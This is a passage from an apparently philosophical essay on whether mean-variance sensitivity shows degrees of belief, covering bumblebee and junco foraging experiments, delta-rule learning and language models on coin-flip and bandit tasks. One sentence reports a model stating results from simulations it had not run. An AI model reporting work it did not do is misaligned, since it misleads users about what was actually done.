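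## Can a system respond to mean and variance without any degrees of belief?

An agent with credences and a cautious utility function will respond to both the mean and the variance of a gamble, but so will several much simpler systems. The more plausible these systems are, the lower the likelihood ratio from the first section becomes. Biologists have argued over a similar question since about 1980. Animals often choose between food sources by the variance of the returns as well as their average. Houston and Rosenström (2023) call this risk-sensitive foraging in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*. The process inside the animals that produces these choices is still unclear.

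### Bumblebees and variable flowers

*Animal Choice Behavior and the Evolution of Cognitive Architecture* (Real, 1991) describes an experiment in which five bumblebees foraged one at a time among 100 blue and 100 yellow cardboard flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres (µl) of diluted honey. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 µl and the rest were empty, so their mean was also 2 but their variance was 8. The bees made 84% of their visits to blue flowers. When Real made blue the variable colour, only 23% of their visits were to blue.

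In another version, a third of the variable flowers held 5 µl and the rest held 0.5 µl, which gives the same mean and a variance of 4.5. The bees still made 62% of their visits to the constant colour, so they weren't just avoiding empty flowers.

Real and colleagues then measured how much extra nectar would make up for the variance. They kept yellow constant at 0.5 µl and varied blue until the bees visited both colours equally. The combinations of mean and variance at which this happened lay roughly on a straight line, with each extra microlitre in the mean making up for about 7 units of variance. A rule that scored each colour by its mean minus 0.14 times its variance would produce such a line, but it doesn't follow that the bees calculate a variance.

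### Averaging a curved payoff

Suppose a bee's gain from a flower is the square root of its nectar. Flowers of one colour always hold 4 µl, which gives a gain of 2. Flowers of another colour are equally likely to hold 0 or 8 µl, so the gain is 0 half the time and 2.83 the other half, or 1.41 on average. A bee that keeps an average gain for each colour and returns to the colour with the higher average will choose the constant flowers. It doesn't need to store the variance or the probability of 0.5. Full flowers affect its average more when they are more common because the bee meets them more often.

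The curve acts like a utility function because it determines how much each amount of nectar counts, but there is no credence here to combine it with.

Bees' energy gains curve in this way. A bee spends time flying to each flower and entering it however little nectar it holds, so doubling the nectar doesn't double the energy gained per second. Cartar and Dill (1990), in *Why are bumble bees risk-sensitive foragers?*, timed bees on flowers holding different volumes of nectar. Their measurements imply that a bee gains about 3.4 joules per second from a flower with 1 µl, 4.8 from one with 2 µl and 5.5 from one with 3 µl. An even mix of 1 and 3 µl flowers averages about 4.4, less than the 4.8 from a constant 2 µl.

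This explanation works only if bees average the rates flower by flower. If they divided their total energy by their total time, the mix and the constant flowers would come out equal, because both energy and time rise in a straight line with volume. Bees do seem to average flower by flower. Cartar and Dill compared the two models on 51 choices from earlier experiments. Flower-by-flower averaging was the only model to predict the choice correctly in 11 cases, while the other was never the only one to be right. (Both were right in another 13.)

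Houston and Rosenström warn against assuming that a curved payoff always leads an animal to avoid variance. That result depends on an average, which the animal may not compute. If its memory favours recent rewards, and it meets a run of empty flowers followed by a run of full ones, it will value the colour with variable rewards highly.

Bees don't always respond to variance in nectar concentration. Waddington (1995), in *Bumblebees Do Not Respond to Variance in Nectar Concentration*, gave ten bees a choice between flowers of two colours, each holding 1 µl of nectar. Flowers of one colour always contained 20% sucrose, and flowers of the other contained 10% or 30% with equal probability. Nine of the ten bees showed no preference.

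The curved-payoff explanation can accommodate this. When the volume is fixed, handling a flower takes about the same time however sweet it is, so energy per second rises almost linearly with sugar concentration. The average over 10% and 30% is then about the same as the value at 20%. An expected-utility maximiser that cared only about energy per second would therefore be indifferent between the constant and variable flowers, as Waddington's bees were. Waddington's result counts against a general dislike of variance, which should have made the bees avoid the variable flowers, but it doesn't count against credences.

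### Juncos and the energy budget

A fixed curve can't explain why an animal avoids variance on one day and seeks it on another. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested four juncos, small North American songbirds. One feeding station gave a fixed number of seeds, and the other gave one of two equally likely amounts that averaged the same number. In each experiment the bird made 12 compulsory visits to each station and then 25 free choices.

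Caraco varied how hungry the birds were and how fast food arrived. After one hour without food, a bird that received 120 seeds an hour was on course for 900 by the end of the day, more than the 602 it still needed. After four hours without food, a bird that received 60 seeds an hour was on course for only 270.

| Energy budget | Experiments | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No clear preference |
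|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

Two of the birds chose between four seeds for certain and an even chance of none or eight, on both a positive and a negative budget. Both took the four seeds when their budget was positive and gambled when it was negative.

This makes sense if the birds must reach a threshold to survive the night. A bird that needs three more seeds is safe with the certain four but has only a 50% chance with the gamble. A bird that needs six more will starve with the certain four, so it can survive only by gambling. The bird could make these choices without estimating its chances of survival, because natural selection could have produced a hunger signal that makes each extra seed count for less than the one before when the bird is well fed, and for more when it is starving.

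Cartar and Dill found a similar shift in nine bumblebees, using nectar volumes that equalised the average energy gain per second. The variable patch received 30.6% of first visits when the researchers topped up the colony's honey stores and 56.7% when they drained them.

The switch is less reliable than these two experiments suggest. Houston and Rosenström cite a review in which only 10 of 35 studies found the switch. They also discuss an experiment on pea plants with roots split between two pots. The plants grew more root in the pot with variable nutrients when nutrients were scarce, and more in the pot with constant nutrients when they were plentiful. Houston and Rosenström dispute the claim that the plants made optimal decisions about risk, but accept that they responded to variability. If a pea plant can show this pattern, the pattern alone is weak evidence of credences.

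### How bad luck teaches a learner to avoid variance

A delta rule moves a running estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward − old estimate),

where η is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. A learner that follows this rule can come to avoid variable options even if its payoffs aren't curved at all.

Suppose constant flowers always hold 0.5 µl and variable flowers hold 1 µl or nothing, with equal probability. Both estimates start at 0.5 and η is 0.8. The learner goes to the colour with the higher estimate, except that it occasionally picks a colour at random. One possible run is:

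| Visit | Choice | Nectar (µl) | Estimate for variable flowers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variable (random) | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Variable | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 to 9 | Constant | 0.5 each time | 0.18 |
| 10 | Variable (random) | 1 | 0.84 |
| 11 | Variable | 0 | 0.17 |
| 12 onwards | Constant | 0.5 each time | 0.17 |

The learner has visited four variable flowers and found two full and two empty. Their average was 0.5, the same as for constant flowers, but the learner's estimate is 0.17. When its estimate was too high, the learner went back and an empty flower lowered it, but when the estimate was too low, the learner stayed away and so had no chance to raise it.

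Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids warm ones too. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the analysis to learners that sample an option less often after bad luck but don't avoid it altogether.

Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, found the effect in simulated bees. They let the learning rules of small neural networks evolve over 500 generations, selecting only for the amount of nectar collected. The successful networks evolved learning rates of around 0.8 and avoided variable flowers, even when their ancestors had met only constant ones. Niv and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the learner chooses, any positive learning rate leads it to visit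 the variable flowers less than half the time. Higher learning rates produce stronger avoidance.

The same networks tracked objective probabilities. When every flower held either 1 µl of nectar or none, and the two colours differed only in how often they held it, the simulated bees divided their visits nearly in proportion to those probabilities. Such a network would therefore pass a simple test of whether it bets more on a coin that lands heads more often.

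An algorithm can avoid variance without forgetting old rewards. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied ε-greedy, a common algorithm that keeps a plain average of all past rewards from each option. It usually picks the option with the highest average and sometimes picks at random. When one option always gives 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, its probability of choosing the safe option approaches one, provided that its random choices become rarer at a suitable rate. Haupt and Narayanan restored risk neutrality by giving more weight to rewards from choices the algorithm was unlikely to make, or by adding a bonus for options it had rarely tried. Neither correction changes how much a reward is worth, so the aversion came from how the algorithm sampled its options.

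It is less clear that real bees work this way. Suppose a learner with η = 0.8 chooses at random on one visit in five and otherwise follows its estimates. In Real's experiment with empty flowers, it would make about 86% of its visits to the constant colour, close to the observed 84%. But it would also make 86% in the version without empty flowers, where the bees made only 62%, and about 82% in Waddington's experiment, where most bees had no preference. A learner that responded to the size of the difference between its estimates could match the bees better. Even then, a simple delta rule wouldn't explain why hungry juncos prefer variable food, especially as Caraco made the birds sample both stations equally before they chose. Still, a mechanism that is wrong for birds could be right for an AI system, and engineers often use rules like these.

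### Policies fixed by training

A trained system may not keep a running estimate. Suppose a designer always shows coin A from the first section with a red label and coin B with a blue one, and uses reinforcement learning to strengthen whichever choice scores better. After training, the designer freezes the system, which now has a policy, a mapping from cues to actions, that amounts to "if red and blue are on offer, choose blue". The coins' objective probabilities shaped this policy, but it doesn't contain a probability. The system would still choose blue if someone secretly replaced coin B with a fair coin.

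The training can also determine how the system responds to risk. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports training five agents, each with a different risk setting, to choose between a certain and a risky option. The agents learned to give up different amounts of average reward to avoid or take risks. The agent with the neutral setting was slightly risk-averse, probably because it had explored noisily during training. Someone who saw only its choices could easily have concluded that it had a cautious utility function.

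These agents received their previous action and reward as inputs, so they could adapt as they went along rather than rely only on a fixed table of cues. In a related experiment in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), agents chose repeatedly between a certain urn and a risky one. Those with neutral or risk-averse settings always chose the certain urn first, which is sensible because a single try reveals what it is worth. An agent that uses what it learns in this way must keep some record of past outcomes. It is hard to tell from its choices alone whether that record is an average, a count or a credence, so calling a system "just a learned policy" doesn't settle whether it has credences.

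### Arithmetic on supplied numbers

With stated odds, a system can respond to mean and variance by doing a sum. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, give a formal example about an AI assistant that tries to keep a user satisfied. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 100. The averages are

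moderate: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

detailed: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

so the assistant should give the moderate answer. But suppose that only one round is left, and that the user has 10 points of goodwill and will leave if they run out. The assistant can now lose at most 10 points, and the averages become

moderate: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

detailed: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9

so it should take the greater risk of a disaster. Like the juncos, it gambles when its reserves are low, although its designer asked it only to maximise total points.

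The agent in this example estimates the probabilities from its own model of the user, and those estimates might well be credences. But if a person types the same probabilities into a prompt, a system can get the same answers without being confident of anything. A student can likewise work out the average winnings on a roulette wheel they know is imaginary.

### Storing a distribution of rewards

Some learning rules track the spread of rewards as well as their average. According to Houston and Rosenström, some researchers hold that neurons in the basal ganglia and cortex learn both. A second delta rule can do this simply, by moving an estimate of the spread towards the latest gap between the reward and its expected size. A system that subtracts some of this spread from its average will avoid variance directly, even without a curved payoff or a run of bad luck. In another model they discuss,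 the spread instead regulates how strongly a surprising reward changes the average, so finding a stored spread wouldn't show that its function is to guide risky choices.

A more elaborate system could store the whole distribution. For Real's yellow flowers, it might record that a third of visits yielded 6 µl and two thirds yielded nothing. It is harder to deny that this system has credences, because it contains a number that matches an objective probability and may use that number to choose. If it uses the record to predict what the next flower will yield, some philosophers would say that it has a credence of one third that the flower will be full.

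One reason for doubt is that a record of proportions leaves out how much evidence there was. Two full flowers out of six give the same distribution as 2,000 out of 6,000, but we would expect an agent to change its mind much more readily after six flowers than after 6,000. This isn't decisive, since an agent could keep a credence after forgetting the evidence for it. A more serious doubt is whether the record is about flowers or only about the rewards that follow a choice.

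### Do bees form subjective probabilities?

Real thinks bees form subjective probabilities, and that these are biased. In the experiment behind this claim, white flowers always held the same amount of nectar. Four fifths of the yellow flowers held one amount and the other fifth held another. Real varied the two yellow amounts and plotted the combinations at which the bees were indifferent between yellow and white.

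The slope of this plot shows how much the rare amount must rise to make up for a small cut in the common one. For a bee that maximises expected utility and gives the common amount a probability of p,

slope = −[p / (1 − p)] × [U′(common amount) / U′(rare amount)].

U′ is the extra utility from a little more nectar. Where the two amounts are equal, the second ratio is 1, so the slope depends only on the probabilities. With p = 0.8, the slope should be −4. Real measured −8.5, which corresponds to p = 0.89, and concluded that the bees treated a probability of 0.8 more like 0.9.

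Real attributes this to small samples. A bee that has tried three yellow flowers has a 51% chance of having met only the common amount, and if it takes its sample at face value, it will treat that amount as certain. This explains why a typical bee would overestimate how often the common amount occurs, but not why bees would do so on average. Bees that meet a rare flower early will underestimate it, and the sample frequencies still average 0.8, the true frequency.

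The measured slope is also uncertain. Its standard error was 2.3, so −8.5 is only about two standard errors from −4, and most of the data came from two bees. More importantly, Real fitted one straight line through all the points of indifference, although utility drops out of the formula only where the common and rare flowers hold equal amounts. On that line the amounts are equal at about 1.8 µl, and nearly everywhere else the rare flowers hold more, up to about 17 µl. Suppose utility is the square root of nectar, the common amount is 1 µl and the rare amount is 4 µl. Extra nectar then adds twice as much utility in a common flower as in a rare one, so the slope is −8 even if the bee weights both amounts by their true frequencies. A curved utility function could therefore account for most of the apparent bias.

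Even if the bias is genuine, the bee needn't represent a probability. With a learning rate of 0.8, a delta-rule estimate moves most of the way to the common amount after each visit to a common flower, and four visits in five are to common flowers. The rare amount would therefore have little influence on most choices, as if the bee had underestimated its probability. Real's method assigns the bees a probability by assuming that they maximise expected utility, so it can't also be evidence that they have credences.

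### Is a running average already a credence?

One could object that this standard is too strict, and that a delta-rule learner's estimate already has every feature we should require of a credence. If a coin like B pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, the learner's estimate for it will hover around 0.8. The estimate rises with each head, falls with each tail and determines how the learner bets. In some settings the delta rule even matches a form of Bayesian updating that discounts old evidence.

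For one thing, a credence is about whether something is the case, while this estimate is about a reward. If the prize rises to 10, the estimate climbs towards 8, but a degree of belief can't exceed 1. With prizes of 20 for coin A and 12.5 for coin B, a learner's estimates for both would centre on 10, so you couldn't tell from those averages that B lands heads more often. A defender could fairly reply that a credence is itself a kind of estimate, of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But this helps only if the learner averages the outcomes themselves, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, which would give an average near 0.8 whatever the prize.

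This also affects whether the estimate can be separated from value. Suppose the experimenter announces that coin B will now pay on tails. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in heads can combine it with the new prizes and lower its bet at once. A learner that stores only average winnings will lower its bet only after losing for a while. As the previous section explained, an observer often can't separate credence from utility from choices alone. The difficulty here is more basic, because this learner has no separate credence to find.

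Whether the estimate counts as a credence may also depend on how widely the system can use it. Someone who is 80% confident of heads can use that confidence to bet, to predict the number of heads in the next 50 tosses, or to decide whether to insure against tails. An average of heads could support all three uses, but a designer might have connected it only to the betting. In that case the marble scales from the first section would be a fair comparison, since they too record the coin's frequency accurately. If the system used the same average for many different decisions, the comparison would be much less apt, and a functionalist would have good reason to call the average a credence even though a delta rule produced it.

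## What do biased-coin prediction tasks show about language models?

In the simplest experiments on learned odds, a language model reads a series of coin flips and gives a probability for the next one. There are no prizes, so the answer can't mix probability with value, as a learner's average winnings do. The experimenter can also calculate exactly what a Bayesian would answer. These tasks are a good way to check whether a model is as-if Bayesian, but they provide much less evidence about how it arrives at its answers.

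### The Beta-Bernoulli model

Suppose a coin has a fixed bias θ, meaning that it lands heads with probability θ on every flip, whatever happened before. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process. A Bayesian who doesn't know θ starts with a prior over all its possible values from 0 to 1. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β:

density at θ ∝ θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1).

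The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If α and β are both 1, the density is the same for every possible bias, and the prior is called uniform.

The probability of a particular series with k heads in n flips is θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this, which adds k to the first exponent and n − k to the second. The posterior is therefore another Beta distribution, with parameters α + k and β + n − k. The probability of heads on the next flip is its mean:

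P(heads next) = (α + k) / (α + β + n).

With a uniform prior, a Bayesian who has seen k heads in n flips assigns probability (k + 1) / (n + 2) to heads on the next flip. After 7 heads in 10 flips, that is 8/12, or about 0.67. This is slightly closer to one half than the observed frequency of 0.7, because the uniform prior has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the prior hardly matters, and the probability is about 0.70.

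This Bayesian only needs to count heads and tails to update. Neither the order of the flips nor the way someone reports them affects her credences, as long as she can recover the two counts.

### How language models respond to coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared this Bayesian with several small open models, including versions of Gemma 2, Phi, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMoE. Most had 2 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers prompted the models with 50 openings such as "I flipped a coin, and the outcome was", took each model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" as the next word, and rescaled them to sum to 1.

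Before reading any flips, every model leaned towards heads. Gupta and colleagues call this lean the model's prior, but it may only reflect how people write about coins. *Express Your Doubts*, discussed in the first section, calls this the completion distribution. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) also suggests caution about treating such a lean as a credence, because it reports that language models can describe a target probability correctly and still show a large bias when they simulate the flips.

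Gupta and colleagues next included the odds in the prompt, with sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." This had little effect on the base models, which were trained only on raw text and still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

This result depends on how one asks, so it doesn't show that a model can't use stated odds. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, compared two ways of asking the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B about a coin. When they read off the model's probability for the next outcome, it rose by 0.74 for each unit increase in the share of heads in a record of 64 flips, but by only 0.01 for each unit increase in a probability reported by a source. When they asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses,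 the model's estimate followed the reported probability and hardly followed the record (a slope of 0.02).

A Bayesian would use the same posterior for both questions. If this model has a credence in heads, it is hard to say which of the two numbers represents it. Smolin and Wilder found that, in other settings, a single number can predict many kinds of answer from stronger models. But predicting the answers of the smaller models in these experiments would take at least a separate number for each way of asking.

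In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, listing actual flips in the prompt moved the models' probabilities closer to the coin's true bias than stating the odds did. As few as three flips helped Llama 3.1 8B considerably. Some error remained even after 100 flips. Larger models weren't clearly better. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model often had larger errors than the smaller ones.

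Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating, and that most of their errors come from poor starting points rather than faulty updates. But they write that "we are not claiming that LLMs themselves are explicitly Bayesian". They ask whether the models make predictions as if they were Bayesian.

### Forgetting old flips

The most informative of these experiments used a coin whose chance of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the next 50. A Bayesian who assumes a fixed bias adapts slowly to the change. If the first 50 flips include 38 heads, she needs 27 tails in a row before she considers tails more likely than heads. If the full 100 flips include 50 heads, her final probability of heads is 51/102, or 0.5, although the true chance is now 0.25.

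The models changed course faster than this. To describe how, Gupta and colleagues gave the Bayesian a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks both of her counts before she adds each new flip:

heads count ← γ × heads count + (1 for heads, 0 for tails)

tails count ← γ × tails count + (0 for heads, 1 for tails)

If γ is 1, she remembers everything and is the ordinary Bayesian. They then found the γ that best fitted each model, and the last two columns below are derived from that value.

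| Model | Best-fitting γ | 1 − γ | Memory in flips, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.09 | 11.2 |

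The memory column is calculated from the total of the two counts. Each flip changes a total of N to γN + 1, so the total stops changing when N = γN + 1, or N = 1/(1 − γ). However many flips the model has read, its prediction therefore has no more weight than a count of 1/(1 − γ) flips.

Once the total has settled, the discounted Bayesian is no different from a delta rule. Let x be 1 if the latest flip is heads and 0 if it is tails. The old heads count is N times the old estimate, so

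new estimate = (γN × old estimate + x) / N.

Since 1/N is 1 − γ, this simplifies to

new estimate = old estimate + (1 − γ) × (x − old estimate),

which is the delta rule from the previous section, with a learning rate of 1 − γ. This learner stores a single number. It has no prior, no posterior and no set of hypotheses about the coin.

The two mechanisms differ only until the total count settles. For a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior, it comes within 10% of its final value after 2 flips if γ is 0.31, and after 23 flips if γ is 0.91. So for most of a 100-flip series, the delta rule fits as well as the discounted Bayesian, and we can't tell from the fit which of them, if either, resembles what goes on inside the model.

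The longest memory in the table is only 11 flips, although Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight. At the other extreme, a model with a γ of 0.31 gives heads a probability of at least 0.69 after any head and at most 0.31 after any tail. This would be more naturally described as mostly predicting that the last outcome will repeat.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the method to a loaded die and to random numbers scattered around an average, with the source changing halfway through in both cases. Again every best-fitting γ was below 1. The distance between a model's predictions and its best-fitting discounted Bayesian was typically less than 13% of their measure of total error, and they conclude that the models are "principled discounted updaters". But as with coins, delta rules would have fitted about as well, because the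 discounted Bayesian settles into one delta rule per face for the die and a delta rule for the average for the random numbers.

### Would a Bayesian forget too?

One could reply that forgetting is what a Bayesian should do if she thinks the coin may change. The experimenters assumed a fixed bias, but the coin they simulated did not have one. Moens and Zénon (2019), in *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection*, explain that a long memory gives better estimates while the source stays the same but slows the learner down when the source changes. *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making* models people's choices using such a Bayesian, who believes that the reward rate may be redrawn from the prior on any trial. A learner who expects a fixed rate is the special case in which the probability of a redraw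 is zero.

This reply is right that discounting doesn't count against a Bayesian interpretation. But discounting doesn't favour one either, because a mixture of delta rules can also approximate this Bayesian, as the title of *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* indicates.

The reply also doesn't easily explain the models with the shortest memories. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior has seen only tails and then sees one head. Even if she were certain that someone had just replaced the coin, she would have only one flip from the new coin, so her probability of heads on the next flip would be at most 2/3. A model with a γ of 0.31 would assign at least 0.69. A Bayesian could match it if she expected nearly every coin to be heavily biased one way or the other, but then we would be choosing her prior to fit the model's answers.

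We can distinguish a Bayesian who expects change from a single delta rule because the size of her step depends on how surprising the flip is. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance before each flip that the coin gets a new bias, drawn from the uniform prior. After five heads in a row, her probability of heads is 0.80. A sixth head raises it to 0.82, which is 7% of the way to 1. A tail lowers it to 0.60, which is 26% of the way to 0, because a tail makes it more likely that the coin has changed. A delta rule moves the same fraction of the way in both cases. Fitting one value of γ to a whole series can't reveal this difference.

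A Bayesian who is sure that the coin is fixed behaves differently again. With a uniform prior, her estimate after n flips changes by

new estimate = old estimate + (x − old estimate) / (n + 3).

This has the form of a delta rule, but the step shrinks as evidence accumulates, from 1/3 for the first flip to 1/53 for the fifty-first. In a model with a γ of 0.88, the step stays at 0.12. A shrinking step would therefore be better evidence of Bayesian behaviour than quick adaptation is. But it wouldn't establish Bayesian computation, because a program could follow this formula by storing only the current estimate and the number of flips.

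### A fixed coin: BayesBench

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned open models on coins whose bias stayed fixed. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 100 flips of a coin with a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of heads, along with instructions that described the coin's bias as unknown. The model had to predict the next flip by answering A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each letter. They asked every question twice, with the letters swapped the second time, to cancel out any preference for a letter.

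The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models often updated too little, so their predictions stayed near one half, while the larger ones often updated too much, so theirs moved too close to 0 or 1.

Samanta and colleagues interpret the second pattern as overconfidence. But instruction tuning may have trained the larger models to put nearly all their probability on the best single answer, as the first section described, even if they represented the coin's bias accurately. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it treats the probability a model gives to an answer as the model's estimate of the bias.

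The prompts also gave the running totals of heads and tails, so the models didn't have to count or remember anything. Even so, the average error of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model varied with how the flips were divided into messages. It was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 points with ten per message, and 18 points with all 100 in one message. The Beta-Bernoulli Bayesian would give the same answer however the flips were divided.

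### Uncertainty about the flip and uncertainty about the coin

Samanta and colleagues point out another limit of their measure, which applies equally to the earlier studies. A Bayesian's probability for the next flip is only the mean of her posterior over the coin's bias. It doesn't show how widely the posterior is spread. Two people who start with a uniform prior can agree exactly about the next flip and still hold very different opinions about the coin:

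| Evidence | Probability of heads next | Variance of the next outcome | Standard deviation of belief about the bias | Probability of heads after one more head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 flips | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 20 heads in 40 flips | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The third column is the variance that earlier sections discussed for gambles, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. It depends only on the probability of heads. The standard deviation in the fourth column (the square root of a variance) measures how unsure the person is about the coin. More flips reduce that uncertainty, but they don't make the next flip of a fair coin less variable.

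The spread of belief about the bias doesn't affect a bet on a single flip. Both people should pay the same for a ticket on the next flip, because its payoff has the same mean and variance for each of them. The spread does matter for learning, as the last column shows, and for bets on several flips. The person who has seen two flips should give two heads in a row a probability of 0.30, while the person who has seen 40 should give it 0.26. A system that stores only the number 0.5 can't distinguish these cases.

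We can therefore look for the spread by matching two predictions and then adding the same new evidence to both. Li and colleagues did this with nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. They measured how many new flips an existing belief is worth, which they call its weight. Suppose the model has seen old flips with a share π of heads and then sees m new ones with a share κ. By varying both shares, one can estimate how strongly the final answer depends on each. If a is the slope for the old share and S is the slope for the new one, then

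weight = m × a / S.

After 64 old flips and 16 new ones, a Bayesian with a uniform prior predicts (1 + 64π + 16κ) / 82. So a is 64/82, S is 16/82, and the weight is 64, the number of old flips. The weight should also be 64 if she read only a summary of the old flips, such as "40 heads and 24 tails in 64 flips".

The models' answers didn't work like this. Li and colleagues took cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate after a record of 64 flips as after a summary of 64 flips, then added the same 16 new flips to each. In four of the six models they tested most closely, the new flips moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In a fifth, they moved it 2.5 times as far after the record. Across all nine models, a record of 64 flips carried the weight of between 20 and 53 flips, and a summary of 64 flips carried the weight of between 9 and 151.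 The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

These results also cast doubt on the idea that each model has its own discount factor. When Li and colleagues measured the next-outcome probability of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 64 recorded flips counted as 17. A discount factor of about 0.96 would produce this weight, but Gupta and colleagues fitted 0.47 to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The two groups worded their prompts differently, and the wording seems to matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues wrote the flips out as a long sentence, as Gupta and colleagues did, the model relied almost entirely on the last 50 of 100. When they added 16 new flips to the end of a line that already listed 64, the model ignored the new ones. No single discount factor could produce both results, since any discounting gives the newest flips the most influence.

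### Newer models and written reasoning

The results changed when Li and colleagues let three of the larger open models write out their reasoning before answering. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. They gave the 64 flips as much weight as 58 to 67 flips, whether the flips came as a record or as a summary.

Li and colleagues propose that without written reasoning, the models keep no count of the evidence and estimate the coin's bias from the text each time. This would explain why layout matters so much and why the problem nearly disappears when the text includes the counts. If so, these models don't store the spread of belief, though they can still respond to the amount of evidence as far as they recover it from the prompt.

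Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models from 2026. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both the summary and the record as worth close to 64 flips. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the record. Users can't switch off Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning step, so its result may depend on counts it wrote out while reasoning. A proprietary model's replies don't show whether the weighting happens in the answer itself or in reasoning before it. Still, at least two recent models pass a test that small models fail, so it would be a mistake to generalise from the 2025 results to all language models.

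A harder task gave similar results. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented eight classes of protein and asked models which class a sample belonged to, given the results of up to six experiments. The prompt supplied the prior and the exact probabilities linking each class to the measurements. The models had to state a probability for every class, which reveals more than a single prediction does.

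Without written reasoning, newer open models such as Gemma 4 often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, their answers came very close to the exact posterior, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. Filbry and colleagues also made a version of the task that has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from simulations it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and closely matched the reference answers.

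If the written steps really produce the answer, these are cases of Bayesian computation in text or code. But they are weak evidence that the model has credences, because the prompt supplied every probability it needed.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether forecasts of real events were consistent when the models supplied their own probabilities. They asked about logically related events, such as a film's rating passing a lower and a higher threshold. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every model and rule tested. When they asked them in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and one version of Gemma 4 did so in one case out of 30. Incoherence doesn't rule out credences, but these results suggest that much of the coherence comes from having the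 earlier answers in the context, just as the weight of evidence seems to come from having the counts there.

### When the model chooses which outcomes to see

In the coin tasks, the model sees every flip, whatever it predicts. In a two-armed bandit task, it sees only the outcomes of the options it chooses. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave this task to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all of which now have stronger successors. On each of 100 trials, the model chose Planet X or Planet Y to search for gold, and the prompt listed its earlier choices and their results. Wang and colleagues ran each condition 200 times and allowed only a one-letter answer, with no written reasoning.

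In one condition, both planets had a 25% chance of gold. At temperature 0, the models chose the same planet on at least 80% of trials in 90% to 97% of runs. After a trial without gold, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian who has a uniform prior for each planet. If she had found gold on 5 of 20 visits to X and had never visited Y, she would estimate the chances at 0.27 for X and 0.5 for Y, so she would have good reason to try Y.

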